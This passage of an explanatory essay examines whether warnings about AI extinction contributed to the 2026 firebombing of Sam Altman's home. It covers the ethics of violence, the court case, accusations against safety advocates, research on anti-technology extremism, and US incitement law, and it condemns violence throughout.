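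But Campbell has a point about the basis for the rule. Yudkowsky says he doesn't think such prohibitions are right in themselves, and that his position is "all still ultimately consequentialism". He would accept that a well-designed AI, without the human tendency to be corrupted by power, might rightly sacrifice one person to save five. His evolutionary story also fits a would-be dictator better than an arsonist, who is likely to end up in prison, though the wish to be a hero could distort an arsonist's judgment too. Still, "strategic" is misleading, because someone who refuses to murder even when his own calculations favor it is not just waiting for a better opportunity.

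Other advocates give an answer that doesn't depend on consequences. Zvi called his essay on the subject *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. After the attack, PauseAI said in a statement quoted by Dossier that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". Some advocates said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the same reasons murder usually is, though they doubted this would persuade anyone considering it.

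People who hold this view deny that one may harm a few to save everyone, no matter how high their p(doom) is. Similarly, a surgeon can refuse to kill one patient for organs that would save five others without doubting that the five are dying.

### Would it show that the danger is unreal?

Yudkowsky accuses some opponents of going further and treating the conclusion that violence is justified as a reason to disbelieve that AI could kill everyone. He calls this an appeal to consequences and writes that it is as if the laws of physics prevented a claim from being true whenever somebody might use it to argue for violence.

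He is right about the logic. A valid argument with a false conclusion has at least one false premise, but that need not be the premise about AI. Someone who is certain that violence would be wrong can reject the claim that it would help, or the claim that morality permits it. Whether a superintelligence would kill everyone depends on what people build and whether they can control it.

Refraining from violence doesn't show that advocates are insincere either. Yudkowsky points to people in 1945 who thought that if every country got nuclear weapons, someone would eventually use them. They worked on international agreements rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove how worried they were, because attacks would not have removed countries' reasons for wanting the bomb.

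### Who is goading whom?

Yudkowsky also accuses some accelerationists of trying to goad safety advocates into violence, both before and after the attack on Altman's home, while the safety movement's leaders were begging people to stay peaceful. He argues that if these accelerationists believed violence would hold AI back, they would be afraid of provoking it. He thinks they taunt because they expect violence by a safety advocate to help their side. He asks "impressionable young people" who see themselves as humanity's defenders not to let themselves be provoked.

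He concedes that only some accelerationists do this. He notes that someone protested in the replies to one of the posts he reproduces, and he writes, "We are observing bad apples and not a bad barrel."

His account of their motives is a guess. Someone who says "if you believed it, you would attack" may want an attack, or may only want to expose what he sees as hypocrisy. Dossier, for one, was thankful that nobody had been hurt. But the effect on a listener could be the same either way. If a young man already believes that AI will kill everyone, the accusers are telling him that violence follows, while safety advocates tell him it doesn't.

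Yudkowsky wants people to disapprove more strongly of those who openly taunt. But he says that people who merely argue that the belief implies violence have a right to say so, and he declines to make a show of worrying that some disturbed person might believe them. This is consistent with the freedom he asks for to warn about extinction. The position of accusers who blame those warnings for what an unstable listener might do is harder to defend, because telling believers that their belief requires violence surely encourages it more directly than telling them that the danger is real.

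## Did warnings about extinction lead to the attack on Sam Altman's home?

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He has pleaded not guilty, and most of what the public knows about his actions comes from allegations by prosecutors and police.

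### The attack and the court case

*Criminal Complaint* (2026) contains the fullest account, an affidavit by FBI agent Alexis Villalobos. It says that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

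The document had three parts. In "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed the names and addresses of people who were apparently AI executives, board members and investors. If he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he wrote, he must "lead by example". In another part, he discussed "our impending extinction". The last part was a letter to Altman, in which he wrote that if Altman lived, he would take it as "a sign from the divine" that Altman should redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

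Federal prosecutors charged the suspect with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

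In June, San Francisco police were trying to identify a young woman who they thought might be a co-conspirator, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). She had phoned the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. On 8 July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

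Two nights after the firebombing, police arrested two other people, aged 23 and 25, after shots were fired near Altman's house. OpenAI said the incident was unrelated to Altman. The Spectator wondered whether the company would say that anyway after two attacks in one weekend. No link between the gunfire and AI is known, so it isn't evidence about the effect of extinction warnings.

### The accusations and the condemnations

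Marc Andreessen, who had compared concern about AI risk to a cult in 2023, posted that the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for the attack. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (2026), an essay by the journalist Robert Wright, cites other accusers. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that "the Doomers" have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and that such ideas "do have consequences".

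Lehane's charge is about cause and effect, while Krishnan's phrase suggests that violence follows from the book's argument. Andreessen went furthest by also alleging legal responsibility.

Altman was milder about safety advocates than his policy chief was. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported that he wrote that fear about AI "is justified" and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". But he called a recent New Yorker investigation of him "incendiary" and wondered whether the attack showed the power of words.

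Safety groups condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. PauseAI condemned it too. Both PauseAI and Stop AI already had rules against violence, which are stronger evidence of their position than a condemnation after the attack.

### What moved the suspect?

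If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, extinction warnings almost certainly influenced him. He wrote about extinction, listed people who run or finance AI companies, and had cited Yudkowsky. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that before the attack he told reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". He also used the handle "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war on thinking machines in *Dune*.

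It is harder to say why Moreno-Gama decided that killing was the answer. According to Mauro Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he reportedly took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. In a podcast interview months before the attack, Moreno-Gama had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives. Mangione's case had nothing to do with AI extinction, so Moreno-Gama may have taken his method from Mangione and his motive from elsewhere. His line about leading by example also suggests this, because he presented killing as his own message, which others still had to hear, not as something the safety movement was already asking for.

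PauseAI and its critics disagree about how much the movement shaped him. The group said he had no role in it. He had joined its server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who had mapped the funding of safety groups, reviewed some of his Discord posts and concluded that "AI existential risk" rhetoric had radicalized him over a long period.

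Both accounts could be true. Thirty-four messages in two years is very few for an activist, but people often read far more on a forum than they write. A man can also become convinced on a forum that AI will kill everyone without anyone there suggesting that he attack somebody.

The defendant's mental state also makes it harder to tell whether the warnings led to the attack. Ward said in April that the defendant was having a mental health crisis, and in July that he had been suffering from acute psychosis. His parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. The court heard in July that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, though Ward was not seeking it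 at that point.

Defense lawyers have reason to stress illness, just as prosecutors have reason to stress planning. The FBI called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", and Moreno-Gama had first checked into a San Francisco hotel four days before it. But a person can plan carefully while delusional. Ward also told reporters that Moreno-Gama had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the reported remark about "Luigi'ing" executives.

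His interest in AI risk probably was not just a symptom of mental illness, since he had joined PauseAI's server about two years before the attack and his parents described his problems as recent. This is some evidence against the idea that, if he was psychotic, he would have fixed on another enemy had he never heard of AI risk. The illness may instead have removed whatever had kept him from acting on a fear he already had. In that case, the attack required both the fear and the illness, and neither was the sole cause.

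Wright sees no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight as a cause than the impression that rich people are blocking any serious discussion of regulation. He mentions Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political group that opposes many AI rules and the candidates who support them. That impression may well be one reason many people are angry about AI. But there is less evidence that it motivated Moreno-Gama, because the affidavit describes his writing about extinction and doesn't mention lobbying. The evidence that the New Yorker article motivated him is weaker still, since his interest in AI risk long predated it.

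### What extremism researchers found in 2026

One case isn't enough to tell whether extinction warnings make violence more common. Extremism researchers have begun to study the wider pattern, mostly by comparing cases and reading what extremists write.

Lubrano, who lectures in international relations at the University of Bath, sees the attack as part of a years-long "quiet escalation". He lists other incidents from the same few months. In Berlin, a group that had earlier sabotaged Tesla burned power cables and left thousands without electricity. Police in Rome detained a man they suspected of planning attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who waged a bombing campaign against modern technology. In Indianapolis, someone shot at the home of a politician who supported a local data center.

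Few of these people seem to have been worried about superintelligence. Lubrano writes that anti-technology extremists generally see technology as a single "mega-machine" that has to be destroyed, and he traces their ideas mainly to anarchist, radical ecological and eco-fascist groups. Most AI safety advocates want to stop or slow one technology, and many of them like other technologies. Lubrano's list suggests that attacks on technology would continue even if every safety advocate stopped speaking out, though it can't show how many there would be. He says no comprehensive global database of such attacks exists yet, so claims that they are increasing rest on incomplete records.

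Abrams, a research fellow at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, blames apocalyptic rhetoric more directly. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and may feel that ordinary ethical rules no longer apply, and she compares this with the Islamic State's use of prophecy. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. That would be roughly 100 million adults, nearly all of whom attack nobody. So although apocalyptic belief may make a few people more dangerous, it is a very poor way of predicting who they are.

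Abrams also spreads the blame more widely than Krishnan or Lehane did. Her examples of alarming talk come mostly from the industry, including Altman's Senate testimony that his technology could "go quite wrong" and Elon Musk's description of AI as a fundamental risk to civilization. Lehane's argument that such ideas have consequences would also apply to Altman, his own chief executive, who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

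In a later article, GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), Abrams cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is better evidence than a few chosen cases because it covers people who never made the news. But fear of technology includes fear of job loss and surveillance, and a person who distrusts every institution might report both fear of technology and support for violence without one causing the other. Very few people who approve of violence in a survey go on to commit any.

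Other researchers look at what the industry promises. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that the terrorism researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage and others blame companies for presenting disruption by AI as inevitable, which they think makes some people desperate. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that the pace of AI, its reach and the small number of people who own it could produce grievances across the political spectrum. That argument is theoretical, and it fits the anger over data centers better than it fits Moreno-Gama, whose document was about extinction, according to the affidavit.

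ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, gives the accusers more support. It divides fear of technology into fears for people's livelihoods, for their bonds with nature and each other, and for humanity's survival. It links the last of these to a particularly violent strain of extremism. People who expect everyone to die may feel that they have nothing left to lose, unlike people who expect to lose a job and can hope to find another.

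The Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, were closer to the safety movement. They grew out of the rationalist community, an online circle in which worry about AI is common. Abrams writes that their leader, Ziz LaSota, came to accept violence as a way of stopping AI. But the killings were not attacks on AI companies, and the dead included a landlord and a US Border Patrol agent. It is therefore doubtful that fear of extinction explains the killings, which makes the case weaker evidence for the accusers than it looks.

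The case of Sam Kirchner, the former Stop AI organizer, is better evidence because his reported threats were against OpenAI. It suggests that a committed campaigner can turn toward violence even in a group that forbids it. But Stop AI expelled him, which a movement that wanted violence would be unlikely to do. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that PauseAI and Stop AI reflect public concern and "do not necessarily lead to radicalisation", and Kirchner's case justifies the qualification "necessarily".

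Several of these writers worry about treating peaceful critics as extremists. Lubrano warns that this could deepen the grievances that extremists exploit. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists* (2026) objects that the label "anti-tech extremism" lumps together people worried about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power. An accusation that broad doesn't help the police identify the few people they should watch.

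### Is anyone else legally responsible?

The Supreme Court set the American test for incitement in Brandenburg v. Ohio (1969). Speech meets the test only if it is intended to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to do so. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a rally that if the government kept suppressing white people, there might have to be some "revengeance". Ohio convicted him of advocating violence, and the Court overturned the conviction because the state's law punished mere advocacy.

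Yudkowsky's op-ed falls far short of the legal test for incitement, because he appealed to governments and did not ask readers to break any law. It also appeared three years before the attack, and courts read the test's requirement of "imminent" lawbreaking narrowly. In Hess v. Indiana (1973), the Supreme Court protected a demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", because he was at most urging people to break the law at some indefinite time.

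The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is even further from incitement, because it is a conditional prediction and contains no call to action. Someone who believes it has a reason to want AI development stopped, but could act on that by writing to a senator. Even Guido Reichstadter's post about shooting AI developers would probably be protected, since he didn't tell anyone to do it or name a time. Moreno-Gama's own document is the closest to incitement of all the texts in the case, because he wrote about urging others to kill and gave them addresses.

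Andreessen may have meant lawsuits rather than criminal charges, but the Constitution limits those too. In NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), Mississippi shopkeepers sued over a boycott. Charles Evers, a civil rights leader, had threatened to break the necks of people who ignored it. The Supreme Court refused to hold him liable for his speeches, partly because the violence came weeks or months later.

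Publishers can sometimes be liable for helping a criminal. In Rice v. Paladin Enterprises (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual the killer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to assist criminals. Neither the op-ed nor the book's title gives instructions for an attack, so Andreessen's legal accusation is wrong, at least about these texts.

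### Moral responsibility and "stochastic terrorism"

Wright thinks people are not morally responsible when someone acts on their words in ways they didn't espouse or mean to encourage. He applies this to everyone in the dispute, including Yudkowsky, Krishnan and The New Yorker. But he also thinks it is legitimate to argue that some speech, even if legally protected, makes terrible acts more likely. Speakers who understand this effect can change how they put things, and the public can judge which kinds of speech deserve condemnation.

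There is some tension here, because if speech can deserve condemnation for the danger it creates, its author must bear some responsibility. Wright could reply that a speaker may be careless without sharing the guilt of the man who threw the firebomb. If a newspaper accurately and carefully reported that a factory was poisoning a river, and a reader burned the factory down, few people would blame the newspaper, even if its editors had known that some readers would be furious. If the editors had exaggerated to sell papers, many people would blame them, though much less than they blamed the arsonist.

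By this standard, the blame depends partly on how good the advocates' reasons are for expecting extinction. Someone who considers the danger a fantasy will find the warnings reckless, while someone who considers it likely will think silence far worse. The blame also depends on how advocates speak. After Kirchner's threats, they could no longer say that violence by a follower was unforeseeable. Many had already been urging people to stay peaceful, but those who kept calling AI developers murderers added to the risk of violence without telling anyone more about the danger of AI.

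The charge of stochastic terrorism isn't absurd, since a speaker who repeatedly described an enemy as vermin could do harm without giving an order. But showing that warnings about extinction made violence more likely would require estimating how much violence there would have been without them, and one attack isn't enough to estimate that. Unless the charge takes into account the speaker's intent or whether the warning was reasonable, it would also apply to a climate scientist whose forecasts frightened someone into committing arson.

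Yudkowsky declines to use this standard against accelerationists and claims the same freedom for his own warnings. He is defending a right to speak, which leaves open whether the warnings make violence more likely. Wright's suggestion that speakers study those effects and adjust their wording is compatible with Yudkowsky's position, and would apply equally to accelerationists.
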